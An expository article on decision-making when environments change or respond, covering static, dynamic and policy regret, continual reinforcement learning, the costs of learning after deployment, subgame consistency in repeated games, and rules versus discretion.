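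Win-stay, lose-shift does much worse than these rates over long periods. It never accumulates evidence, so it keeps losing 0.08 a round. Over a million rounds with one swap, it loses about 80,000, whereas √(*SAT*) is 2,000.

### How much change is too much?

If a coin toss decided in every round which option was better, no agent could average more than 0.5. The benchmark for dynamic regret would still average 0.9, so the agent's regret would grow by 0.4 a round however clever it was. To guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero, one has to limit the changes. Liu and colleagues consider limits on three quantities:

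- the number of times the benchmark switches;
- the *total variation*, found by taking the largest change in any option's payoff from each round to the next and adding these up;
- the *path length*, the total distance the best choice moves, which applies when the options lie on a scale, like prices or doses.

Total variation, Δ, is useful when payoffs drift a little in every round, so that counting changes would be pointless. The guarantee for this case comes from balancing two sources of regret that depend on how far back the agent looks. Suppose the agent treats each block of *m* rounds as if nothing changed within it. Learning afresh adds about √*m* to the regret in each block, or about *T*/√*m* over all *T*/*m* blocks. Ignoring the drift within blocks adds at most about Δ*m* in total. Longer blocks reduce the first source of regret and increase the second. The two are equal when *m* is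 (*T*/Δ)<sup>2/3</sup>, which makes the total regret about Δ<sup>1/3</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

Over a million rounds with a total variation of 1, the agent should use blocks of 10,000 rounds and loses about 1 per cent a round. If the total variation is 1,000, it should use blocks of 100 rounds and loses about 10 per cent a round. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in problems where the agent picks a point on a continuous scale and the loss curves upwards on either side of a single best point.

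The agent needs to know Δ to choose the right block length. If it doesn't know Δ, it can run a second learning process that tries different settings, but it loses additional reward by doing so.

The guarantee also depends on what the agent sees. Liu and colleagues assume that it learns only the loss from its own choice, with some noise. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that after each round it learns the loss that every possible choice would have brought. For the same kind of loss and a path length of *P*, the guarantee in that paper is about *T*<sup>1/3</sup>*P*<sup>2/3</sup>, compared with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>*P*<sup>1/3</sup> for Liu and colleagues. With a million rounds and a path length of 1, these come to 100 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. An agent that sees every loss never has to give up reward to find out whether another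 option has improved.

### One algorithm for stable and changing environments

An agent may not know whether its environment is stable. Qian and Wei point out that a stable environment with a few temporary disturbances can look exactly like one that changes repeatedly. Algorithms designed for low static regret keep old data and explore little. Those designed for low dynamic regret discard old data and explore more, which is wasteful if nothing changes. In the example with 10,000 rounds and 24 changes, the first kind would explore in roughly 1 per cent of rounds and the second in roughly 5 per cent.

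Qian and Wei ask whether one algorithm can achieve the best rates for both kinds of regret. Their answer depends on whether the environment reacts to the agent.

An agent chooses between two options in each of 10,000 rounds, which are divided into 100 blocks of 100. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0, except during one stretch of *L* rounds in each block, when it gives 1. *L* can vary between blocks but is never more than 50, so always choosing the safe option does at least as well as always choosing the other. The agent can follow either of two plans in a block.

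- **Ignore the second option.** The agent has no static regret, and its dynamic regret is *L*/2.
- **Explore.** In each round the agent tries the second option with probability 0.1, and if it pays 1, stays with it until it stops paying. The trials cost at most 5 on average. The agent takes up to 10 rounds on average to notice a good stretch, which costs at most another 5. Its dynamic regret is therefore at most 10, and its static regret at most 10 − *L*/2.

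If *L* is 20 or less, an agent that ignores the second option loses at most 10 by either measure. If *L* is more than 20, an agent that explores gains more from the good stretches than it loses by looking for them. So one of the plans is satisfactory whatever *L* is. The agent doesn't know *L* in advance, but it can track both regrets and adjust how often it uses each plan, using a method that goes back to Blackwell and keeps both regrets low in the long run.

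This fails if the second option stops yielding rewards as soon as the agent finds it, as might happen against an opponent who watches the agent. The agent then loses reward by exploring but never benefits from the good stretches. Qian and Wei prove that such an environment can force a dynamic regret of order *S*√*T* on any algorithm with a static regret of order √*T*, when √(*ST*) would otherwise be possible. For 10,000 rounds and an *S* of 25, that is 2,500 instead of 500. Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert had proved a similar result for noisy rewards in 2021.

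When the environment's changes are fixed in advance, Qian and Wei's algorithm achieves both optimal rates at once, apart from logarithmic factors. It requires payoffs without noise, so the result doesn't cover the two options that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The agent must also know how many changes to expect. Researchers don't yet know whether an algorithm can do without either condition.

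### An agent with no probabilities at all

Monderer and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, put no limit on how the environment changes and use a more modest benchmark. Their agent has no probabilities for what the environment will do. The payoffs stay fixed, but the agent doesn't know them at the start. In one example, Bob has just got married and makes tea or coffee every evening before his wife comes home. How much she likes it depends on her mood, which may vary from day to day in any way. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

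| | Good mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 10 |
| Coffee | 30 | 2 |

Bob can judge each drink by the smallest fraction of the best possible payoff it could bring, a standard Monderer and Tennenholtz call the *competitive ratio*. On a good day, tea brings 1/30 of what coffee would, and on a bad day, coffee brings 1/5 of what tea would. If Bob knew the table, he could therefore make coffee every evening and be sure of at least a fifth of the best possible payoff.

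Bob doesn't know the table, so he has to fill it in. On most evenings he makes the drink with the best worst-case ratio based on what he has seen so far. On a small share of evenings, which he picks at random, he also chooses the drink at random. If he learns his wife's mood each evening after serving her, this policy meets the standard on almost all evenings with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. The time it needs grows only moderately with the size of the table and the precision he wants.

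The random trials are essential. Suppose Bob follows a rule with no randomness, and his wife happens to be in a good mood exactly when the rule tells him to make tea. He then only ever sees 1 for tea and 2 for coffee. He would see the same if the 30 and the 10 in the table were swapped, but tea would then be the right drink. Since he can't tell the two tables apart, he makes the same drinks under both and must fail under at least one.

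If Bob learns only his payoff and not the mood behind it, even a randomised policy can't guarantee the competitive ratio, because he doesn't know what payoff the other drink would have given him that evening. He can still secure the best guaranteed payoff, which is 2 from coffee, on all but at most one evening. To do this, he tries each drink once and then each evening makes the one whose worst payoff so far is highest. This policy doesn't require randomising or any knowledge of moods.

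Bob's choices depend on the past mainly while he is learning. Once he has seen the whole table, he makes coffee nearly every evening. His wife's mood may follow any pattern, so yesterday's mood isn't a reliable guide to today's. Arbitrary change therefore gives him a reason to be cautious but not to keep adjusting. An agent benefits from continuing to adjust when changes are rare, slow or regular enough for recent results to be informative.

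### When the best agent never stops learning

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning from rewards, usually treat learning as a search for a good policy that ends when the agent finds one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) attributes this view partly to the theory of Markov decision processes. Because every such process in its standard form has an optimal stationary policy, researchers design agents to find it and then stop learning. The paper recommends also treating learning as adaptation that never ends, but it leaves open how to evaluate agents that have no best policy to reach.

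*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea precise. It starts with a set of base policies and describes a learning agent as one that chooses among them after every new experience. The agent stops learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same base policy. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if none of the best available agents ever stops learning.

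In the example with two options, suppose the base policies are "always the first" and "always the second", and the odds occasionally swap at random. An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift chooses a base policy after every result. It never stops learning, because another loss is always possible. The best agent never stops learning either, because any agent that settled on one option would be stuck with it after the next swap.

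The classification depends on the base policies. If we add the best agent to the set, it counts as having stopped learning from the start, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the set in some such way can nearly always turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. Similarly, we can turn a history-dependent policy into a stationary one by putting more of the past into the state. Abel and colleagues reply that practical limits fix the choice of base policies. For example, if a designer builds a neural network of a certain size, the base policies are all the settings of its weights, and learning means adjusting those weights. With the base policies fixed in this way, the definition is useful to designers.

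They illustrate the definition with an agent that moves around a grid. There are ten versions of the grid, with different walls and rewards, and at every step there is a chance of one in a thousand that the version changes. The agent sees where it is but not which version it is in. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

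new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate).

In this experiment, the latest result includes the estimated value of what comes next. In one version the step size α stays at 0.1, and in the other it shrinks towards zero, so the agent gradually stops learning. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned the higher average reward. Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising, since they designed the problem so that no fixed policy could remain best.

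The drawback is that if we apply the formula to a single payoff with α at 0.1, the estimate stays about as noisy as an average of the last 19 results, even after a million rounds. But if the payoff suddenly changes, the estimate moves at least halfway to the new value within seven results. An ordinary average of 1,000 past results would need 1,000 more to move that far.

### Continued learning in an unchanging world

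Continued adjustment can help even if the laws of the environment never change. Sutton, Koop and Silver's *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) compares algorithms that converge on one solution with algorithms that *track*, which keep adjusting to recent experience. It finds that tracking can beat every converging algorithm on a simple problem with fixed dynamics, and that it has the same advantage in a program that learned to play Go.

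To an agent that sees only part of its environment, moving from one part of a fixed world to another can look just like a change in the world. Take the two options that swap odds, and suppose the chance of a swap is always 1 per cent per round. The dynamics are then fixed, and a full description of the state would include which option is currently better. An agent that can't see which is better and averages all past results will conclude that each option yields about 0.5, which is true in the long run but doesn't help it choose. Win-stay, lose-shift earns about 0.81 because the odds usually stay the same for a while.

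Go also has fixed rules, but it has far too many positions for a program to evaluate each one separately. A program with limited memory can benefit from fitting its judgements to the kind of position it currently faces, even if they would be poor for other kinds. In a further experiment, Sutton and colleagues let an algorithm learn its own step size. This made a very large difference in the long run when the problem required tracking, but only a small one in a similar problem where the algorithm could converge.

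### Changing goals to make up for a wrong model

Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's *Coping with Complexity* (1984) presents a model in which an agent with mistaken beliefs does better by changing what it wants.

A factory manager divides a fixed number of labour hours between production and maintenance. If she assigns *x* hours to production, the output is

−*x*<sup>2</sup> + *bx* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant loss from theft. The manager doesn't know about the theft. She thinks the output is −*x*<sup>2</sup> + *bx*, and after each period she works out what *b* must be to explain the result. Suppose *b* is 100 and *c* is 1,000. The best choice is 50 hours, which gives an output of 1,500. The manager mistakes the stolen output for a sign that production hours are less productive than they are, so her estimate of *b* is too low. Starting from 20 hours, she settles at about 36, with an output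 of 1,309.

Now suppose she also cares about production work for its own sake, by an amount that starts at zero and changes when results surprise her. She comes to value production work more if she increases her production hours and the result is better than she expected, or if she cuts them and the result is worse. With these equations, every surprise is one of these two kinds, so her liking for production work grows until her hours settle. She ends up at about 39 hours, with an output of 1,387. She does better even if we count only output and ignore any enjoyment she gets from the work.

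Her new goal partly cancels the error in her beliefs. The gain depends on where she starts and how much is missing. A manager who suspected a constant loss could do much better. She could work out both *b* and *c* from the results of two periods with different hours, then go straight to 50 hours. The model therefore supports changing one's goals only for an agent that can't find the flaw in its beliefs or has no time to look.

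An agent may also suspect that its beliefs are flawed without knowing how. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that fears none of the models it considers is true. It worries less when one of them has explained past observations well, and hedges against error when none has. Its concern therefore rises and falls with the evidence, which can make its behaviour cycle.

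### Learning after deployment, and what it costs

Developers usually train a reinforcement learning system and fix its policy before putting it to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should instead keep learning from the rewards they receive in use. Their argument applies only when the environment is too complex for the system to find an optimal policy with its available memory, computing power and time, and when a reliable reward signal remains available. A program that has solved checkers doesn't meet the first condition, because it already plays perfectly and so can't gain from further learning.

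Where both conditions hold, Behdin and colleagues give four reasons a fixed policy will fall behind. The system's own actions change its environment, as when recommendations alter what people like. The environment also changes for reasons outside the system's control, such as the seasons or wear on a machine. The people in charge may revise the system's goals. Finally, it will meet situations nobody foresaw in training. They add that a system can never return to an earlier history, but that is equally true of the checkers program, which has no reason to keep learning.

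Their main evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers take one and a half to two hours to collect feedback and release an updated model. With these updates, it showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. In 2021, the taxi service Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with riders and learns from the outcomes as they arrive. It brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

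These gains are substantial, but Behdin and colleagues don't compare either product with the same system frozen after one good round of training, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from continuing to learn. They do make that comparison in a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while the learning agent maintains its performance. The test is clean, but it covers only a case where the environment was certain to change.

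One objection is that developers already adapt their systems by retraining them when performance drops. Behdin and colleagues accept that this counts as adaptation if the system itself decides when to retrain. They object to leaving the timing to people, because performance declines between retrainings. How much this matters depends on how fast the environment changes. If performance falls by only 1 per cent in a year, yearly retraining is nearly as good as continual adaptation.

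Continued learning also leads to forgetting. A neural network that learns a new task often loses its skill at an old one, because the same weights serve both. The Q-learning agent on the changing grid has a simpler version of this problem, because it keeps only one set of estimates. Learning the third version of the grid overwrites what it learned about the first, so it has to start again when the first returns. An agent that stored a policy for each version would only have to recognise which version it was in. Discarding old data therefore makes most sense when old conditions are unlikely to return.

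A policy that keeps changing is also harder to verify. To check an agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift, a tester needs to look at only four cases, one for each combination of two options and two possible results. If the agent's choice can depend on the last 20 rounds, there are 4<sup>20</sup> cases, or about a trillion. A test on Monday is also weak evidence of what the agent will do on Friday, after it has learned from four more days of data. Lyft's developers, whom Behdin and colleagues quote, admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before extending the system worldwide, they repeatedly switched between the old and new policies in live use to measure the effects.

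Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either if the world changes. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. This is a good answer where conditions drift, but it relies on someone noticing a problem after the system has begun to act differently. Testing a fixed policy can reveal some problems beforehand.

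The reward signal can also go wrong. A worn sensor may report failures as successes, and a system that learns from it will get worse while its recorded rewards improve. A fixed policy can't degrade in this way. Behdin and colleagues limit their case to signals that the system can trust, but a system in use may have no independent way to check. A sudden fall in its recorded rewards could mean that the environment has changed and the system needs a new policy, or only that the sensor is faulty.

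## What changes when others respond to how one acts?

A slot machine's odds do not depend on how someone plays it, but other people may change what they do because of how an agent has acted or how they expect it to act. A past event may therefore matter even when it no longer affects what anyone can do or gain, because others remember it and act on it. Game theorists disagree about whether rational players should take such events into account.

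### The argument for ignoring the past

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In games that last for many rounds, theorists usually rule out empty threats by also requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium in every *subgame*, which is the rest of the game from some point on.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten held that players who reach two subgames with the same options and payoffs should play them the same way, however they got there. This principle, now called *subgame consistency*, applies to games the demand to act the same way whenever the same situation recurs. Harsanyi and Selten called this kind of invariance "an indispensable requirement" for a rational theory of how players settle on one equilibrium among several.

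Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, turn the idea into a general method. Their players use strategies that depend on the past only through *payoff-relevant* facts, which affect what the players can still do or gain. If two firms fish in the same lake, the number of fish left is payoff-relevant, but once both firms know that number, which of them took more last year is not. Maskin and Tirole argue that such strategies are the simplest form of rational behaviour, that they disregard past events that no longer matter, and that they keep minor causes from having major effects. Economists also like these strategies because restricting players to them leaves fewer equilibria, and so gives sharper predictions.

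It is hard to say which facts are relevant, since their relevance can depend on how others act. If one firm plans to retaliate against overfishing, last year's catch matters to the other firm. Maskin and Tirole therefore look for the coarsest description of the past such that, if everyone else ignores what it leaves out, no player has a reason to consider it. They show that there is only one such coarsest description. Finer descriptions can also meet this condition, because each player may attend to a fact only because the others do. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping" and exclude it, but they do not claim that it is irrational.

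The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that stationary strategies make players oddly unable to learn from experience. Suppose two people are bargaining over a sum of money, and one has the strategy of always demanding half. If she demands 60 per cent seventeen times in a row, the other must still expect her to demand half the next time. Maskin and Tirole reply that this example suggests a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. In that case, the state should include their beliefs about those preferences, and seventeen demands for 60 per cent would change those beliefs.

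### Threats that sustain cooperation

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a harder case for subgame consistency, because the players know everything about each other's preferences. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
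| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so in a single round rational players both defect. They earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose they play infinitely many rounds and discount later payoffs by a factor γ. Every round offers the same options and payoffs, and nothing that happened earlier is payoff-relevant. Subgame consistency therefore requires each player to choose the same way in every round. But if the other player's choices never depend on the past, defecting now doesn't reduce one's later payoffs, so the only equilibrium in which both players ignore history is for both to defect in every round.

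Players who respond to history can do much better. Suppose each cooperates until someone defects and defects for ever afterwards, a strategy known as *grim trigger*. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ<sup>2</sup> + … = 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. The threat isn't empty in the usual sense, because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply.

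The two players cooperate in every round, as if they had stationary policies, but only because of what each would do after a betrayal.

This arrangement breaks down when the players know which round is last. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* explains, both players will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect it. They therefore defect in the second-to-last round too, and so on back to the first.

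But this depends on the last round having only one possible outcome. *Credible equilibrium* (Ismail, 2022) describes a game with three actions, C, D and E, which two players play twice. They get 4 each if both choose C, 3 each if both choose E, and 1 each if both choose D. If one chooses E and the other C, the one who chose E gets 5 and the other gets nothing. All other combinations give both players nothing. The players can plan to choose C in the first round and E in the second, threatening to switch to D in the second if anyone departs from C in the first. This gives them 7 each, whereas a player who departs from C gets at most 5 + 1 = 6. If the second round could not depend on the first, the best they could do in equilibrium would be to choose E twice, for 6 each.

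History-dependent strategies can also support much less attractive outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the other could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player might defect in every second round while the other always cooperates. The first then averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. The exploited player still gets more than the 1 that permanent defection would bring, so the threat of permanent defection can keep the arrangement going if γ is at least about 0.85. A theory that allows so many outcomes predicts very little, which is a good reason for an economist to prefer strategies that ignore history, but not a reason for the players to use them.

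### Must a punishment hurt the punisher?

Ismail criticises grim trigger on other grounds. The player who carries out the threat earns 1 a round instead of 3, although the game is the same as before the betrayal. In what Ismail calls a *credible equilibrium*, a player who acts differently in two identical subgames must get the same payoff in both. Ismail concludes that permanent defection is the only credible equilibrium of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are.

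The criticism has some force. After a betrayal, both players would gain by starting afresh, and if they expect to do that, the threat won't deter anyone. But they could choose a different punishment, in which a player who has defected must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. A player who refuses has to make amends in the next round instead. If γ is at least 2/3, a player gains nothing by betraying the other or by refusing to make amends. The victim earns 5 in the penalty round, and so has good reason to carry out the punishment. Ismail's definition also rules out this punishment, because it requires the victim's payoffs to be equal rather than just no lower. That seems too strict if the aim is to exclude threats that people wouldn't carry out.

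Subgame consistency is therefore a requirement on how players coordinate, and individual rationality doesn't imply it. If a player knows that the other will defect after a betrayal and cooperate otherwise, they have an ordinary reason to act differently in the two cases, because after a betrayal defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

### Rules and discretion

Others may also respond to what they expect an agent to do later. An agent that always does what is best in the present situation can then end up worse off than one that is unable to do so. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made this argument about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They had set out to show that policymakers could use the standard methods for controlling a physical system, but concluded the opposite.

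One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose houses there would be worth 10 to their owners, floods would do 50 in damage, and dams to prevent the floods would cost the government 30. Once the houses exist, the government does best to build the dams. People foresee this and build, which leaves society 20 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could not build dams, nobody would build houses, because the flood damage would exceed their value.

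Inflation works in a similar way in their model. Unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected, and rises when it is lower. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and society's loss is four times unemployment plus the square of inflation.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
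| 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

Whatever people expect, the government minimises the loss by choosing 2 per cent inflation. People therefore come to expect 2 per cent, and the loss is 24. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment and a loss of only 20.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one given what has already happened, assuming that the policymaker will choose in the same way later. Such a policy does worse here than the best plan, which is inconsistent because the government will want to abandon it once people have acted on it. If it did, the government would be time inconsistent even though its aims hadn't changed and it had learned nothing unforeseen. Nor does the problem require a conflict of interests, since it can arise even in a society of identical households (Stokey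 2003, *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*).

This result doesn't support acting the same way whenever a situation recurs, because the government that chooses afresh each time already does that. It builds dams whenever there are houses on the plain and chooses 2 per cent inflation in every period. Like Maskin and Tirole's players, it also ignores past events that no longer affect payoffs.

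Patents show how a better rule may have to depend on the past. Once someone has invented a drug, the best policy from then on is to let anyone make it, but people who expect that policy won't spend money inventing drugs. A law that grants patents for twenty years treats the same drug differently in its nineteenth year and its twenty-first, because of when someone invented it.

A binding rule can respond to new circumstances too. Kydland and Prescott allow a policy to depend on anything people can observe, so a rule might cut taxes in every recession. It could even specify in advance how the government would revise its policy in light of results. The government gives up only the freedom to choose again after others have acted on their expectations. That freedom is still useful when something happens that nobody thought to include in the rule.

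The government could do without a binding law if it were capable of resolute choice and the public knew it. A threat can also work, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose people expect stable prices until the government first breaks its promise, and 2 per cent inflation ever after. By breaking the promise, the government reduces its loss from 20 to 16 once and then increases it from 20 to 24 in every later period. If it gives each period more than half the weight of the one before, it does better to keep its word.

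### Treating different games alike

An agent can sometimes gain by acting the same way in different situations. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study agents who apply one rule to several games, such as a shop that refuses every late return because "it is against our policy". Economists usually explain such rules by the effort they save. Heller and Winter show that such rules can also serve as commitments if others learn them.

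In their main example, two players face one of two games, each with probability 1/2. In both games, the players get 9 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0, and the defector gets 9.5 in the first game and 8.5 in the second. The first game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, while in the second each player does best to cooperate if the other does.

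Players who do what is best in each game defect in the first. Even if they cooperate in the second, they average only (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Suppose instead that both follow a rule of acting the same way in both games. If one cooperates in both, the other averages 9 by cooperating in both and (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9 by defecting in both. Neither can gain by defecting, so they can cooperate throughout and average 9. If a player tells the games apart to get the extra 0.5 in the first, the other player in the model sees this before choosing, and both defect in both games.

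Ignoring information can also solve the problem of the last round. Suppose a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. The store earns 5 if a competitor stays out, 2 if it accepts the competitor's entry, and 0 if it starts a price war. The competitor gets 1, 2 and 0 respectively. A store that keeps track of how many competitors are left has no reason to fight the last one. It therefore has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first, so they all enter. A store that ignores the number can fight every entry as a matter of policy. If the series is likely enough to continue, this is an equilibrium in which every competitor stays out. Against ten competitors, the store earns 50 instead of 20.

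A rule for how one acts can influence others only if they know about it. A store whose policy nobody has heard of pays for its price wars without deterring anyone. Heller and Winter assume that each player sees the other's rule, which simplifies how people gradually learn it from experience or reputation. They also prove that following such rules brings no gain on average in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In those games, whatever one player gains the other loses, so becoming easier to predict doesn't help.

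### When it pays to be unpredictable

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and pays the other a dollar if they don't. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, uses the game to show that a theory of rational play can't always recommend a definite action to each player. Whatever pair of actions it recommended, one player would do better to show the opposite side of the coin.

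Suppose the player who wants a match shows heads with probability *p*, and the opponent knows this. The opponent then shows whichever side the player shows less often, and the player loses |2*p* − 1| dollars a round on average. With *p* at 0.7, that is 40 cents. The loss disappears only when *p* is 1/2, so the safe policy is to toss the coin afresh in every round. This policy is stationary even though the player's actions vary, and it requires the player to ignore all earlier rounds.

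Varying one's actions according to a pattern gives no such protection. A player who alternates between heads and tails loses a dollar every round once the opponent notices the pattern. A deterministic policy that adapts to past results is no safer against an opponent who knows it, because the opponent can see the same results and work out the player's next move.

Tossing the coin keeps a player safe from exploitation but misses winnings against a weaker opponent. If the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a player who always shows heads wins 20 cents a round on average, while one who tosses the coin breaks even on average. A player who adapts can find and exploit the opponent's habit, but in doing so forms a habit that a cleverer opponent could exploit.

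This need for randomness comes from having an opponent who can reason about the player. Kydland and Prescott note that in games against nature, an agent can always do as well as possible without randomising. Even against an opponent, a player doesn't literally have to toss a coin. Van Damme points out that one can also read the probabilities as other people's beliefs about what the player will do. A player with a definite plan is just as safe if nobody else can guess it.

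### Ordinary regret and policy regret

An agent that doesn't know how others will respond has to learn from results. The usual measures of regret can then be badly misleading, because they assume the others would have done the same things whatever the agent did.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate in the first round and then always copy the agent's last move. An agent that defects for 100 rounds against this opponent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 104 in all. Static regret compares this total with what another fixed action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. The opponent defected in 99 rounds, so always cooperating against the same moves would have earned only 3, and the agent has no static regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 300.

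Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the agent with what it would have earned by taking one action from the start, including the effect on how others behave. Let *u<sub>t</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>t</sub>*) be the reward in round *t*, which may depend on all the agent's actions so far. The two measures are

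ordinary regret = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u<sub>t</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u<sub>t</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>t</sub>*),

policy regret = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u<sub>t</sub>*(*a*, …, *a*) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u<sub>t</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>t</sub>*).

The table applies them to 100 rounds against the copying opponent.

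| What the agent does | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Alternates, starting with cooperation | 253 | 51 | 47 |

No way of playing makes both regrets small here, since they always add up to at least about 1 per round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, state more generally that in some environments, if one regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the other must grow in proportion to that number.

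They illustrate this with an agent that gets 1/2 for repeating an action it took in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching to another, and 0 whenever its last two actions differed. But an agent can avoid both kinds of regret in this example by taking one action twice, then another twice, and so on. It then gets 1 and 0 alternately, which averages 1/2. The copying opponent allows no such escape, so the theorem still holds.

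### Learning how others respond

Policy regret is the better measure against an opponent who reacts, but an agent can't always keep it low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for any learning method, there is an opponent against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the agent has two options. There must be at least one that it picks first with a probability of one half or more. If the opponent withholds all later rewards whenever the agent picks that option first, the agent loses at least half of those rewards on average. It would have lost none by starting with the other option. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both options earn the same from the second round on.

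An opponent playing grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. This threat keeps two players cooperating when both know about it, but a learner that doesn't know about it and defects once to see what happens permanently loses the benefits of cooperation.

The agent's prospects are better if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's last *m* actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari adapt ordinary learning methods to this case by making the agent repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average payoff. Against the copying opponent, a block of 100 rounds of cooperation averages at least 2.97, because an earlier defection can lower the payoff only in the first round. A block of defection averages at most 1.04. The agent therefore soon learns to cooperate, which it would never do if it judged each round separately.

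The best block length balances two sources of regret. With blocks of τ rounds, the agent makes only *T*/τ decisions in *T* rounds, and learning from so few adds about √(τ*T*) to its regret. The opponent is still responding to earlier actions in the first *m* rounds of each block, which adds at most *mT*/τ in total. If *m* is small, the best τ is about *T*<sup>1/3</sup>, and policy regret is then about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, the agent should use blocks of about 100, and its regret averages around 0.01 a round. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, later work proved that no method can improve on this rate in general.

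This gives an adaptive agent a reason to be consistent for a while. It has to keep doing the same thing long enough for others to react, or it will never find out how they react.

The conflict between the two regrets can also disappear if the opponent is another learner pursuing its own interests. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if both players use methods with low ordinary regret, and neither reacts much to the other's last few moves, both also have low policy regret. They show that several standard methods react slowly enough. But both players can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with low ordinary regret must defect in nearly every round, so two such learners end up with 1 each instead of 3. Neither has much policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation wouldn't have changed what the other did.

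Learning is harder still in games where the state also changes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an agent that plays many games of fixed length against an opponent who responds to its policies. They show that the agent may be unable to learn efficiently even if the opponent has a short memory. With two actions, ten states and ten steps in each game, the agent has 2<sup>100</sup> policies that depend only on the state and the step. If the opponent can respond to each policy in an unrelated way, the agent may have to try a vast number of them. The agent can learn efficiently if the opponent's rule for responding stays the same from game to game and gives similar responses to similar policies.

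*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games in which the agent sees only part of the state, as when a self-driving car shares the road with drivers who adjust to it. The agent keeps a set of models of the game and the opponent that fit what it has seen, and chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. The limit on how long it keeps a policy doubles from 1 game to 2, 4, 8 and so on, but it changes policy early if the results contradict the model. An agent whose models were never contradicted would need only about 20 policies for a million games.

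Its policy regret grows roughly as √*T*, and Arora proves that no method can achieve a slower rate of growth. Over a million games, that is about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for the method that uses blocks, ignoring constants that may be large. The rate is lower because the opponent's way of responding is fixed, whereas the block method must also handle rewards that change arbitrarily over time.

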